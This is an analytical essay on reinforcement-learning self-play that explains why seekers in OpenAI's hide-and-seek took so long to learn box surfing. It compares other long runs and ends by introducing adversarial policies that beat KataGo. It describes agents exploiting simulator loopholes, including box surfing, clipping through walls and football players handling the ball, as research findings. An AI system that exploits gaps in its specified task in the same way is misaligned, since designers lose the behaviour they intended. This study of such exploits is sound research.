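While seekers can still push a ramp up to the fort, surfing is the slower way in. In the earlier example, a seeker takes 60 timesteps to reach the fort by box and finishes on +24. If it needs only 40 timesteps to bring a ramp there, it finishes on 104 − 40 = +64, which is 40 points more than by surfing. Once the hiders lock the ramps far away, the ramp route fails and leaves the seeker on −144, so surfing scores 168 points more. The times are invented, but locking the ramps makes surfing the better choice instead of the worse one whenever the ramp would have been quicker.

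The incentive to surf grows gradually because hiders don't all learn ramp defense at once. If hiders secure the ramps in a fraction $q$ of games, and a seeker can't tell beforehand which games those are, surfing gains the seeker $168q - 40(1-q)$ points on average. This is positive once $q$ exceeds about 19 percent, so seekers may have had an incentive to surf well before ramp defense was routine.

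An experiment could separate the two causes more cleanly by resuming training from a policy saved during the ramp-use stage, having the simulator lock both ramps at the edge of the play area in every game, and counting the episodes until seekers surf. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* reports no such test, so timing is the only evidence for separating them.

### Five steps before any reward

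To surf into a fort, a seeker has to drag a spare box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, grab the box under it, and push toward the fort without letting go. Completing only the first four steps usually earns it no reward. If each step has a one in ten chance of following the previous one, a complete ride happens in one game out of 100,000. If the chance is one in twenty, it happens in one game out of 3.2 million. Small differences in the seeker's habits therefore greatly affect how often it completes the sequence.

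Seekers had already learned some of the steps in box surfing. They had been climbing ramps since the third stage and could drag objects. But grabbing a box while standing on it and then pushing is useful only for surfing, so earlier stages gave no practice in it.

Even if seekers completed a ride by accident in only one of every 100,000 games, they would have done so about 2,700 times in 270 million games. The delay was therefore probably the time training needed to reinforce a useful behavior that was almost never in the data, rather than the time before the first ride. A simple model shows why this can take so long.

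### A toy model of the wait

The model is only an illustration and does not describe OpenAI's algorithm. A policy chooses between a usual action and a rare one. It takes the rare action with probability $p$, which earns $D$ more than the usual action. Training adjusts a single number $\theta$, which sets $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$.

The average reward is $Dp$ plus a constant. Plain gradient ascent changes $\theta$ in proportion to how steeply the average reward rises with it, and this slope is $Dp(1-p)$. A small change in $\theta$ in turn changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. With a learning rate $r$, the probability therefore grows at

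$$\frac{dp}{dt} = rD\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

The plateau occurs because the growth rate of $p$ depends on $p^2$. A rarely taken action contributes little to the average reward, so $\theta$ moves slowly. When $p$ is small, a given change in $\theta$ also increases $p$ very little. The probability of an action that is ten times rarer therefore grows a hundred times more slowly in absolute terms, or ten times more slowly relative to its current value.

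The equation has an exact solution. The time to get from a starting probability $p_0$ to $p$ is

$$t = \frac{G(p)-G(p_0)}{rD}, \qquad G(p) = -\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p} + 2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When $p_0$ is small, the term $1/p_0$ is much larger than the others, so the wait until the action is common is about $1/(rDp_0)$. With $p_0 = 0.0001$, the wait divides up as follows.

| Probability reached | Time, in units of $1/(rD)$ | Share of the wait until 50% |
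|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 5,001 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9,005 | 90% |
| 1% | 9,909 | 99% |
| 10% | 10,004 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 10,017 | 100% |

In the model, half of the wait passes while the action's frequency rises from one game in 10,000 to two, and 99 percent passes before it reaches one in 100. If the whole wait were scaled to 270 million episodes, the action would take about 267 million to reach 1 percent of games and only 3 million more to reach 50 percent. Someone who watched a few dozen games every day would see no surfing for days and then see it often, although its probability had been rising the whole time.

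Under the formula, whether surfing appears before a run ends depends partly on $D$ and $p_0$, because the wait is inversely proportional to both. If seekers in another run had been half as likely to complete a ride when ramp defense set in, surfing would have taken 540 million further episodes instead of 270 million. OpenAI's published curves stop at 500 million episodes, so a run of that length would have ended with four stages.

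### How real training departs from the model

The model follows the exact average over all possible games, whereas PPO learns from a sample. OpenAI's training buffer held 320,000 chunks of play, each ten timesteps long. That is at most about 13,300 full games, and fewer if each agent's play fills its own chunks. A ride that occurs in one game out of 100,000 would be missing from most buffers. When one does occur, everything else that happened in those games also affects the update, and a ride that ends badly by chance makes the next one less likely. The probability of a ride therefore moves in occasional jumps, some of them downward, rather than rising smoothly.

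PPO can also move much faster than the model once the evidence is clear, because a few dozen updates at the edge of the clip can make a rare action common. OpenAI's algorithm also rescaled the advantages in each buffer to a standard size, so its step size depended on how a ride compared with the rest of the buffer and not directly on the points gained. The clip is therefore unlikely to explain a delay of hundreds of millions of games. The delay more likely arose because the buffers contained too few rides to give clear evidence.

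Another departure connects rarity with the missing incentive. OpenAI added a small bonus for randomness, called an entropy bonus, with a weight of 0.01. In the toy model, such a bonus replaces $D$ with

$$D + 0.01\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For an action that reduces the policy's reward, this expression is zero at $p \approx e^{100D}$, so the probability settles there rather than falling to zero. With $D = -0.1$, it settles at about 1 in 22,000, and with $D = -0.2$ at about 1 in 500 million. A modest difference in how much surfing reduced reward while ramps still worked could therefore have greatly changed how rare surfing was when it began to increase reward. OpenAI's bonus applied to single movements and grabs, not to whole rides, so the same mechanism should apply with different numbers.

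The delay between action and reward adds to the problem. PPO credits an action according to how much better or worse things then go than the value function predicted. In OpenAI's settings, a prediction error $l$ timesteps after the action has weight $(0.998 \times 0.95)^l$, which halves about every 13 timesteps. If a seeker first grabs a spare box 60 timesteps before it sees a hider, the sighting counts toward that grab at about 4 percent of its full weight.

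The value function can bridge this gap, but only after it has trained on enough successful rides. It then predicts a better outcome whenever a seeker stands on a loose box beside a ramp. Reaching that position raises the predicted outcome, so the steps that led to it receive credit too. Seekers would therefore tend to learn the sequence from its end backward. Until the last steps are fairly common, the algorithm treats dragging a box to a ramp as wasted time.

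Mathematicians have studied such plateaus in simpler settings. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under exact gradient ascent, the gap between this type of policy and the best policy shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, with a constant that depends on the starting policy. The toy model behaves the same way, since $1-p$ shrinks like $1/(rDt)$ at the end and $p_0$ sets the wait at the beginning. The paper also proves that an entropy bonus makes convergence much faster. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a task with only three actions in which the number of updates needed grows at least exponentially with how far ahead rewards matter, even though the algorithm uses the exact gradient and starts from a reasonable policy.

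*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) came closer to the staircase shape of hide-and-seek. It studied agents that learn several things with one shared network. What the agent already does well determines which data it collects, and updates for one skill can disturb another. Under these conditions the agent learns one thing at a time, with a plateau before each, even where learning them together would be faster. All three results concern a fixed task. In self-play the opponents change during the plateau, which can shorten the wait by making the rare action more valuable, or end it by removing the opportunity before any agent has learned to use it.

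### What the sequence depended on

OpenAI's experiments show that a run can easily get stuck before it reaches box surfing. In most of them, the researchers measured the time to ramp defense rather than to box surfing, but surfing depends on ramp defense, so anything that prevents ramp defense also prevents surfing.

The default policy, which has 1.6 million parameters, took 34 hours to reach ramp defense with batches of 64,000 chunks. With batches of 32,000, the agents needed only slightly more games. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, training never converged and the agents never reached ramp defense. Noise in the estimated direction of improvement shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so it is about 2.8 times as large with 8,000 chunks as with 64,000. The abrupt failure suggests that below some batch size, noise undoes progress as fast as training makes it, since noise that only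 slowed learning should cause a gradual decline. The researchers don't say whether they adjusted the learning rate for the smaller batches, which might have let some of these runs converge.

The value function's inputs mattered just as much. When the researchers gave it only the agent's own observations instead of the full state of the world, the agents reached ramp use but not ramp defense within the same computing budget. A likely reason is that moving a ramp away helps a hider only later, when the hider is inside its fort and a seeker it can't see finds no way in.

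The researchers also report that some changes to the game made learning much slower, such as changing the minimum number of elongated boxes or giving each agent its own lock instead of a shared team lock. The way the network combined information about objects mattered less. A simpler design that averaged the objects needed more games than the standard one, which can weigh them against each other, but it used less computing per game and took slightly fewer hours overall.

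The researchers then removed random variation from the game step by step, keeping the batch size constant.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 |
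| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

Walls make the clearest difference. All three versions with random walls reached six stages, even with one agent per team and a fixed set of boxes, and none of the four versions without walls got past ramp defense. A likely reason is that walls can form some sides of a fort, so hiders need fewer boxes. In one of OpenAI's sample games, a lone hider completes its fort with two boxes and an interior wall. On an open floor it would need boxes on every side, which is harder to learn than running away behind a movable shield.

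The researchers found that more variety made learning easier, even though the policy had to cope with more situations. Rare sequences may explain why. Suppose a success takes three unlikely steps, each with a 1 percent chance, so that it happens once in a million games. If one starting layout in 500 already completes two of the steps, the chance of success in those layouts is 1 percent, and the overall rate rises to about 21 in a million. The policy can learn the trick in those layouts and then extend it to the others, whereas a game with one fixed layout has no easier starts to learn from.

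The version with no walls and one to three agents per team is the most informative about surfing. It had ramps, loose boxes and ramp defense, apparently everything that makes surfing possible and worthwhile, yet surfing didn't appear. But the researchers don't say how long they trained each version. If they stopped this one 200 million episodes after ramp defense appeared, agents in the standard game hadn't learned to surf by that point either. "Four stages" may therefore mean that the agents would never have learned to surf, or only that they hadn't yet.

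Hide-and-seek with a food reward also went through four stages, ending with hiders locking the ramps at the edge, and the same doubt applies to it. In the simplified version with one fixed room and one ramp, a fifth stage of this kind was close to impossible because the hiders pulled the only ramp into their room, so seekers had nothing to climb.

This suggests another way surfing might have failed to appear. If hiders in the standard game had also pulled the ramps into their fort, instead of locking them at the edge of the play area, seekers would have had no way onto a box. Or hiders might have started locking every box for some other reason before any seeker learned to ride one. Hiders already knew the actions needed for both defenses, and nothing in the rules favors locking the ramps at the edge, which left seekers an opening.

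Repeated runs would be the best evidence of how likely surfing was, but OpenAI published few. The main curves average three runs. Even if all three reached box surfing, the true success rate could be as low as 37 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Box surfing also appeared in two of the versions in the table and in the runs with separate networks for each agent, which makes luck a less convincing explanation. Surfing seems likely under OpenAI's default settings, given nearly 400 million games. "Bound to appear" would be too strong, since removing the walls or quartering the batch size produced runs without it.

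### Could curiosity replace the opponent?

If rarity was the main obstacle, rewarding agents for trying new things might seem a more direct remedy than waiting for an opponent to create the need. OpenAI tested part of this idea by training agents in the same kind of world with no game to win, rewarding them only for novelty. The agents started in one quarter of the area so that they had somewhere to explore.

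In the simplest version, the program counted how often it had seen each state of the world and gave a reward of $0.1/\sqrt{N}$ on the $N$th visit. The reward was therefore 0.1 on the first visit and 0.01 on the hundredth. When the count included only the boxes' positions on the floor, a single agent learned to find its way around and moved boxes a great deal. When the researchers added the boxes' rotation and velocity, the agent moved them less. When the count included everything the agents could observe, in runs with one to three agents, box movement fell substantially.

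The program divided each quantity into 30 intervals, so the position of one box has 30 × 30 = 900 possible values. Adding one angle and two velocity components raises the number to 30⁵, or 24.3 million. Almost any small nudge then produces a new state, so an agent can collect rewards for novelty without moving a box across the room. The researchers concluded that someone has to choose by hand which features of the world are interesting. They also tried random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights, and the agent earns a reward where the prediction is poor. This did slightly better than counting when the agents' full observations were included.

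The comparison measured how far agents and boxes moved, which is only a stand-in for useful behavior. The researchers report no run that added a novelty reward to hide-and-seek itself, which would have been the natural test of whether curiosity makes surfing appear sooner. The experiment suggests that novelty alone gives agents little reason to carry out a long sequence of actions such as building a fort, because every step is as new as any other.

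A count based only on box positions would also give agents no reason to ride a box instead of dragging it, so the designer would have to think of riding in advance to reward it.

### Did anyone else get box surfing?

None of three later projects based on hide-and-seek reports box surfing, but none was a close test of it either.

*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) used agents that fly like drones. Ramps would have been pointless, so the researchers left them out and gave the hiders' rooms doors and windows that movable props could block. They also changed the rewards so that hiders earned points for each opening they closed. Training went through four levels of increasing difficulty. The hiders learned to run away and then to shut themselves in, and the seekers learned to chase. The replication counts a seeker's flight through a window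 as "ramp use", although no tool is involved.

The replication's claim to be faster than OpenAI compares different units. It sets 2.3 million steps to build shelters against OpenAI's 25 million, but OpenAI's figure counts whole games, which amount to 6 billion timesteps. The corrected gap is far larger, but it is weak evidence about efficiency because the replication rewarded its hiders for closing doors, whereas OpenAI's hiders had to discover that this was useful. When the researchers trained hiders without the graded levels for 3.3 million steps, the hiders only ran away. It is unsurprising that they built no forts, since they had only as much experience as about 14,000 of OpenAI's games provide.

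These agents did find exploits. Seekers passed through walls by hitting them at high speed, and hiders wedged themselves into corners to avoid the collision penalty. The training curves cover somewhat more than 18 million steps, or about 75,000 games of hide-and-seek. A physics fault triggered by one fast collision can evidently appear thousands of times sooner than box surfing, which takes five steps. Box surfing would not have helped in this game because the agents could fly.

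The Madrona simulator is the project best equipped to test surfing. *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) describes a rebuilt hide-and-seek environment that runs tens of thousands of games side by side on one graphics processor. It reached 1.9 million timesteps per second, about 270 times the speed of OpenAI's published simulator on a 32-thread desktop processor. At that speed, the paper estimates, the 115 billion timesteps needed for the full sequence would take about a day and a half on a single graphics card, with forts and ramp use in under four hours. OpenAI's simulator on the desktop processor would need 40 days to reach ramp use.

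The day and a half is a projection. Shacklett and colleagues measured the simulator's speed and ran preliminary tests of a full training system, but they report no trained agents and no stages. They also mention seven phases, whereas OpenAI counted six. Surfing might not carry over, because Madrona has its own physics code. A seeker could ride a box only if the new version also lets agents push themselves along while off the ground and keeps the grab as it was. Still, at that speed a university group could repeat the run with dozens of different seeds and count how many produce surfing, to test whether it was bound to appear.

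The newest project, *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026), addresses rarity differently, by starting with agents that already know what ramps are for. It has a pretrained AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, play a version of hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker. The hider prepares the scene and then hands over to the seeker. Each acts by writing short Python programs and sees only a first-person picture, which a second AI system generates from the geometry of the simulated world.

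The agents improve by taking notes. After each round of five games, the hider and the seeker separately review what they did and saw, then add lessons to a playbook, a collection of text files they read before the next round. The playbooks start empty and hold everything the agents learn between rounds. Chi and colleagues trained the system that draws the pictures, but they describe no training of the agents' own weights.

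Hiders were building shelters by round 4, at most 20 games into the run, and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10, at most 50 games in. OpenAI's agents had needed about 25 million and 100 million games. Chi and colleagues warn against treating this as a ratio of efficiency, because their model had already learned about objects and tools from an enormous amount of other data. In one recorded game, a seeker's jump from a ramp fell short of the wall, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again. A policy that starts out random lacks the knowledge to make that correction, so it learns a better position for the ramp only after chance has put the ramp there often enough for the training updates to favor it.

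This result supports the view that rarity, rather than the difficulty of the physical movements, explains much of OpenAI's long wait for forts and ramps. It comes from one recorded run and does not extend to box surfing, since the milestones in *AgentGarten* stop at ramp use. The seekers had no need to surf without ramp defense, and the report describes no seeker riding a box.

Prior knowledge might even make surfing less likely. In the real world, a person can't drive a box across the floor by standing on it and pushing, so a pretrained seeker might not try what a random policy eventually does by accident. But a seeker that once noticed a box sliding under it could write this down and use it in the next game, without waiting for thousands more accidents. To find out which happens, someone would have to let such agents play until the hiders lock the ramps away.

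## Do other long self-play runs pass through similar stages?

Hide-and-seek is only one game, and the timing of its stages comes from a handful of runs. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI also used self-play to train agents for Go, chess, video games and simulated sports, in runs that lasted from hours to months. Some of them recorded how the agents' behavior changed during training. Those records help show whether long runs usually pass through stages and whether exploits like box surfing tend to appear late.

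### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each game uses a newly generated map, and the agents learn from screen pixels and the game's points. Training covered 450,000 games.

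A program grouped short stretches of play into 32 clusters of similar behavior, and the researchers measured how often each cluster occurred as training went on, so they did not have to decide in advance which behaviors to count. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, the statistics covered only what someone had thought to measure. Clustering could in principle pick up an unexpected trick like box surfing, although a person would still have to look at the cluster and work out what the agents were doing.

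The paper plots three of the 32 clusters over time, all of them ordinary tactics. Waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear became common early. Following a teammate who was carrying the flag became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common toward the end, but the agents were returning to a tactic they had used earlier in training.

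Some of this change may come from the rewards rather than the opponents. In hide-and-seek, the reward stayed the same throughout. In Capture the Flag, each agent had its own internal rewards for game events, and the training procedure replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones, including their rewards. Early on, the agents' rewards heavily weighted picking up the opposing flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team capture a flag doubled. The larger penalty gives an agent more reason to defend its base, even if its opponents play as before. However, these rewards spread because the agents that had them won more games, so competition still drove the change indirectly.

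### Humanoid football

The players in the football project have 56 controllable joints each and play two against two. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, first taught them to move by imitating an hour and 45 minutes of human motion capture. The players then practiced four drills, such as dribbling and shooting, before a population of 16 learned the full game by playing against each other. This last stage ran for 80 billion environment steps, which took about six weeks.

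The researchers tracked eight statistics of play and divided the run into two phases. In the first 24 hours, or 1.5 billion steps, the players learned to run, get up after a fall and win the ball. They also became worse at dividing the work, because both teammates chased the ball. In the second phase, one player increasingly went for the ball while the other moved into space. By the end, in over 85 percent of the timesteps when a team had a player close to the ball, it had only one there, and 6 percent of touches were passes.

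The researchers also tested what the players were paying attention to by moving one object on the pitch to a random position and calculating how much this changed a player's action probabilities. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate. By the end of training, it had less than five times as much. The players had learned to take account of each other, although the rewards did not directly encourage passing or good positioning.

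The late behaviors were therefore skills, but unwanted behavior appeared when the researchers left out the drills. In two of three such runs, the players never learned to run and crossed the pitch by rolling on the floor. In the third, they could run, but they moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands, which the simulated rules allow. Rolling is easier to learn than running, and players that relied on it remained weak. Box surfing was nearly the opposite, since it was slow to appear but beat a defense that had stopped everything else.

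Football used the same physics engine as hide-and-seek, MuJoCo, but its players move differently. The hide-and-seek simulator pushes agents directly, whereas a football player can only turn its joints and has to push against the ground to move. This removes the loophole that allowed box surfing without changing the engine, which supports OpenAI's explanation that surfing came from the movement rule. The support is only indirect, because the pitch has no boxes to ride and motion-capture training also steered players toward human movements.

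### Go and chess

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned Go from self-play without studying human games. Its progress is fairly easy to follow because Go has standard corner sequences, called joseki, that human players learn. David Silver, the project's lead researcher, told Dharna and colleagues that over 40 days of training AlphaGo Zero discovered all the human joseki. It then began to replace some of them with sequences that humans didn't know, which human professionals now study. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, shows five joseki that the program discovered and five that it favored at different stages. These examples fit Silver's account, but they aren't enough to establish that the program found every human joseki.

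Of all these records, the dropped joseki come closest to the counter-strategies in hide-and-seek. A corner sequence stays standard only while neither player has a clearly better move partway through. If the program finds a better reply for Black, White has a reason to avoid the whole sequence, even though White's own moves have not changed.

AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) plotted how often the program played popular human chess openings during training, and reported that it had discovered each of them independently. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) gave a more detailed timeline, following the network through a million training steps.

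They looked inside the network as well as at its moves. For a given checkpoint and layer, they fitted a linear formula, called a probe, that tried to predict a human chess concept from the network's internal activity. One such concept is material, roughly the value of each side's remaining pieces. If $c_m$ is the true value of the concept in position $m$, $\hat{c}_m$ the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ the average true value, the probe's score is

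$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}.$$

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average. When the score rises from one checkpoint to the next, the network has started to represent something related to the concept. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the network uses the concept to choose moves.

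The network learned the importance of material mainly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and recognizable openings followed between 25,000 and 60,000. For the first 25,000 steps, it gave all 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. Within about 10,000 more steps, it adopted the most popular one, advancing the king's pawn two squares. McGrath and colleagues suggest that a good opening brings a tangible advantage only once the network has learned enough about the value of pieces. This resembles the delay in box surfing, which the seekers had no incentive to try until the hiders changed their defense, but the chess network's incentive came from its own earlier learning.

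The network adopted and dropped some opening moves quickly. For example, after both sides had advanced their king's pawns, it learned that advancing the queen's pawn was a reasonable second move for White, then dropped this move almost as fast in favor of bringing out a knight.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the study, compared checkpoints from games between them before he had seen the other measurements. The network at 16,000 steps lost material in complicated exchanges, and the one at 32,000 steps took advantage of this. The network at 64,000 steps was better at judging attacks on the king, and the one at 128,000 steps knew better which attacks would fail. In games that started from sharp, tactical openings, training from 32,000 to 64,000 steps added 365 Elo points, and training from 64,000 to 128,000 steps added 152. Each version could beat its predecessor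 by exploiting a weakness in its play, but this didn't require a new trick as distinct as box surfing.

Across repeated runs, the order of the early stages varied less than the final choice between strategies of similar strength. A second run acquired the concepts in much the same order, but preferences in openings differed. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which White's bishop attacks a knight, Black has two popular replies. In two of four runs, the system chose one reply with a probability of about 90 percent, and in the other two it strongly preferred the other.

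The runs didn't retrace human history either. One measure of how varied the first move is, in bits, is its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of move $i$. With 20 equally likely moves, the entropy is 4.32 bits. After a million steps it had fallen to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in three runs, equivalent to choosing evenly among about seven or eight moves. Recorded human play went the other way, from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century. People started with one favorite and added alternatives, while the network started with everything and narrowed it down. Any resemblance between the stages of training and the stages of human discovery is therefore limited.

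McGrath and colleagues describe mostly slow refinement after about 60,000 steps, but two features of the study make this weaker evidence against a late qualitative change. The training procedure cut the learning rate to a tenth at 100,000, 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000 steps, so the final rate was 10,000 times smaller than the initial one. That alone would have made a late qualitative change harder to learn. The probes also test only for concepts defined by the makers of an existing chess program or by the researchers themselves. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) used AlphaZero's training history to look for chess concepts that human games lack, which a list of human concepts would have missed, and found some that four top grandmasters could study.

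### Wrestlers, StarCraft and Dota 2

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) set simulated bodies against each other in a race, a blocking game, sumo wrestling and a penalty shootout. The agents learned to run, block, duck, tackle and fool their opponents. At least one transition in these runs, from basic movement to competitive skills such as wrestling, came partly from the training schedule. The researchers rewarded movement such as walking and standing at first, then phased this reward out over the first 10 to 15 percent of training. They also gave successful defenders in the shootout extra points for touching the ball and staying upright, because this made the defending look more realistic.

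The longest run was OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it trained for 180 days spread over ten months and beat the world champions. Early on, it preferred large group fights to gathering resources, which brought quick wins or long losses. Later it concentrated resources on its strongest heroes and avoided fights when it was behind. This description relies on comments from human players, and the researchers say the style of play is hard to analyze rigorously. They also changed the game, the network or the training setup more than twenty times during the run, so a new style may have come from a change in the game rather than a discovery by the agents.

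OpenAI Five shows how early learning can delay or prevent later behavior. Roshan is a powerful monster that weak agents can't defeat, so the agents learned to avoid it, and they no longer tried to fight it once they were strong enough to win. The researchers varied Roshan's health during training so that it was sometimes easy to kill. This gave the agents easier starting points for learning a fight they would otherwise rarely practice, much as random walls seem to have done for behaviors in hide-and-seek.

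Rerun, a second agent, trained for two months on the final version of the game. When its heroes began to use an item called Divine Rapier, their reward and skill rating fell. With the item banned, the agents kept improving. The researchers suspect that the original run avoided this decline because they introduced the item only after they had made every hero share the team's reward fully. A new behavior in the middle of a run can evidently make agents worse, and this may depend on what they learned before.

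According to Berner and colleagues, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league of agents, some of which were trained specifically to beat particular groups of others. Training also used statistics from human games to guide decisions such as the order in which to construct buildings. Both features make AlphaStar less useful for judging what agents discover when they have only each other to learn from.

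The 2026 project *AgentGarten* has the same limitation. Its agents built shelters before they used ramps, as in hide-and-seek, but they began with a pretrained model's knowledge of objects.

### How late were the late behaviors?

| Run | Length | What the researchers tracked | What became less common | What rose later | Skill or exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | 500 million episodes | Movement and locking of objects, plus watching games | Pushing ramps to the fort | Box surfing, then surf defense | Exploit, then skill |
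| Capture the Flag | 450,000 games | 32 clusters of behavior | Following the flag carrier | Home defense | Skill |
| Humanoid football | 80 billion steps | Eight statistics of play | Both teammates chasing the ball | Passing and positioning | Skill |
| AlphaGo Zero | 40 days | Corner sequences | Some human joseki | The program's own joseki | Skill |
| AlphaZero in chess | 1 million training steps | Human concepts and openings | An early queen's pawn advance | Refined openings and attacks | Skill |
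| OpenAI Five | 180 days | Comments from human players | Group fights at any cost | Gathering resources when behind | Skill |

All six runs passed through stages in the loose sense that some behaviors became common after others and some later faded. The runs differ in why one stage follows another. In football, a player has to learn to stay on its feet before it can pass, and this would also be true against a fixed opponent. Hide-and-seek has the clearest chain in which each side's new strategy defeats the other side's previous one. Agents that learn a fixed task can also show plateaus and sudden improvements, so this pattern doesn't prove that there was an autocurriculum.

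Comparing how late these changes came is harder, because the percentages depend on when the researchers stopped training. Box surfing came 76 percent of the way through the published hide-and-seek curves, while football's main transition came after 2 percent and recognizable chess openings had emerged by 6 percent. McGrath and colleagues call their million steps of chess training "an arbitrary training time". If OpenAI had continued hide-and-seek to a billion episodes, surfing would have appeared at the same episode but only 38 percent of the way through.

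A more informative comparison is how much longer each run continued after its last reported new kind of behavior. The football run lasted more than 50 times as long as it took for teamwork to begin to emerge, and the chess run lasted about 17 times as long as it took to establish the basic openings. The gap before box surfing was much shorter by this measure, since surfing appeared after about 3.5 times as much training as ramp defense. On this evidence, a long period without new kinds of behavior often does mean that only refinement remains. But the comparison overstates this pattern, because the football and chess researchers mostly measured things they already expected to matter and could have missed other changes.

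### Do late exploits need loosely specified physics?

Box surfing is the only late exploit in the table. One explanation is that exploits require a simulated physical world. Go and chess have exact rules and no physics simulator to break, so a program can only make legal moves, and people call a surprising legal move a discovery rather than an exploit.

An exploit of this kind needs a gap between the coded rules and what they are supposed to represent. Chess has no such gap, because its rules are themselves what the designers want the program to play by. The hide-and-seek code was also exact, and it carried out box surfing correctly, but its rules only approximated a world in which people and objects behave more or less normally. Simulated football has a gap too, because real football forbids handling the ball and the simulated game doesn't. Some players took advantage of this even though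 the simulated physics was working correctly.

Even chess training can leave small gaps for environment exploits. In the runs that McGrath and colleagues studied, the training program capped games at 512 single moves, a limit that ordinary chess does not have. If games that reached the limit counted as draws, a losing player would gain by dragging them out. A competent opponent would normally win long before then, so the opportunity is slight, but length limits and rules for ending games early are still worth checking when looking for exploits in board-game runs. Strategic blind spots in Go programs are not environment exploits, because the weakness is in the policy.

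The table doesn't show that loose physics is enough to produce late exploits either. Football and the contests of Bansal and colleagues both used MuJoCo, and their main results are skills rather than exploits. *Neural MMO* (2019), which introduced a game world for large numbers of learning agents, describes competition as "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself". Competition can only bring out what the environment allows. Football gave agents one ball, while hide-and-seek gave them many objects to move, grab, lock and climb on, and these actions could combine in ways nobody had checked.

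It seems most plausible that staged change is common in self-play, but that late exploits also require an approximate world with enough possible combinations and an opponent that defeats the easier strategies. There is only one clear case, so this remains a hypothesis. A good test would change only the movement rule in hide-and-seek and see whether seekers find a different exploit or the run ends at ramp defense.

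### Which runs have a published timeline?

All of these comparisons rest on a biased sample. A paper on a game-playing program usually has to show how strong the finished program is, and recording how its behavior changed is extra work. Teams are also more likely to publish such a record if something interesting happened. Suppose 100 teams run self-play and 10 see a striking series of stages. If 80 percent of the striking runs and 20 percent of the others lead to a published timeline, 8 of the 26 published timelines (31 percent) will show striking stages, although only 10 percent of the runs had them.

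Some runs have less dramatic results. For a master's thesis, *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) built a competitive world with realistic physics, partly because earlier work had shown that competition could produce behavior that is hard to learn otherwise. The experiments produced "some simple emergent strategies". We can't tell whether the environment offered too little to learn or the runs were too short, because we don't know how long the agents would have needed to get further. A survey that left out results like this would make staged discovery look more reliable than it is.

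Researchers also choose which behaviors to report from a run. Jaderberg and colleagues plotted three of 32 behavior clusters, presumably because their rise and fall was easy to see and explain. The joseki in *Learning to Play* are sequences that a Go player can recognize. Reports may instead underrepresent exploits, since developers fix some of them before the final run.

Researchers who still have saved checkpoints could correct some of this by playing old versions against new ones, as McGrath and colleagues did for Kramnik, and clustering the games to look for behavior that the original team never counted. This would cost far less than repeating the training and would also work for runs that seemed too uneventful to write about at the time.

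## What does long self-play fail to find?

Long self-play led to the discovery of box surfing, but running self-play for a long time does not guarantee that it finds every loophole. The best evidence for this comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself and is far stronger than any human. In 2022 researchers trained another program to beat it. That program plays Go at a beginner's level, but it won almost every game by exploiting a weakness that KataGo's long training had not removed.

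### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who will win. It can also search ahead before it moves, and its users measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the version they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and, above 128 visits per move, better than any human.

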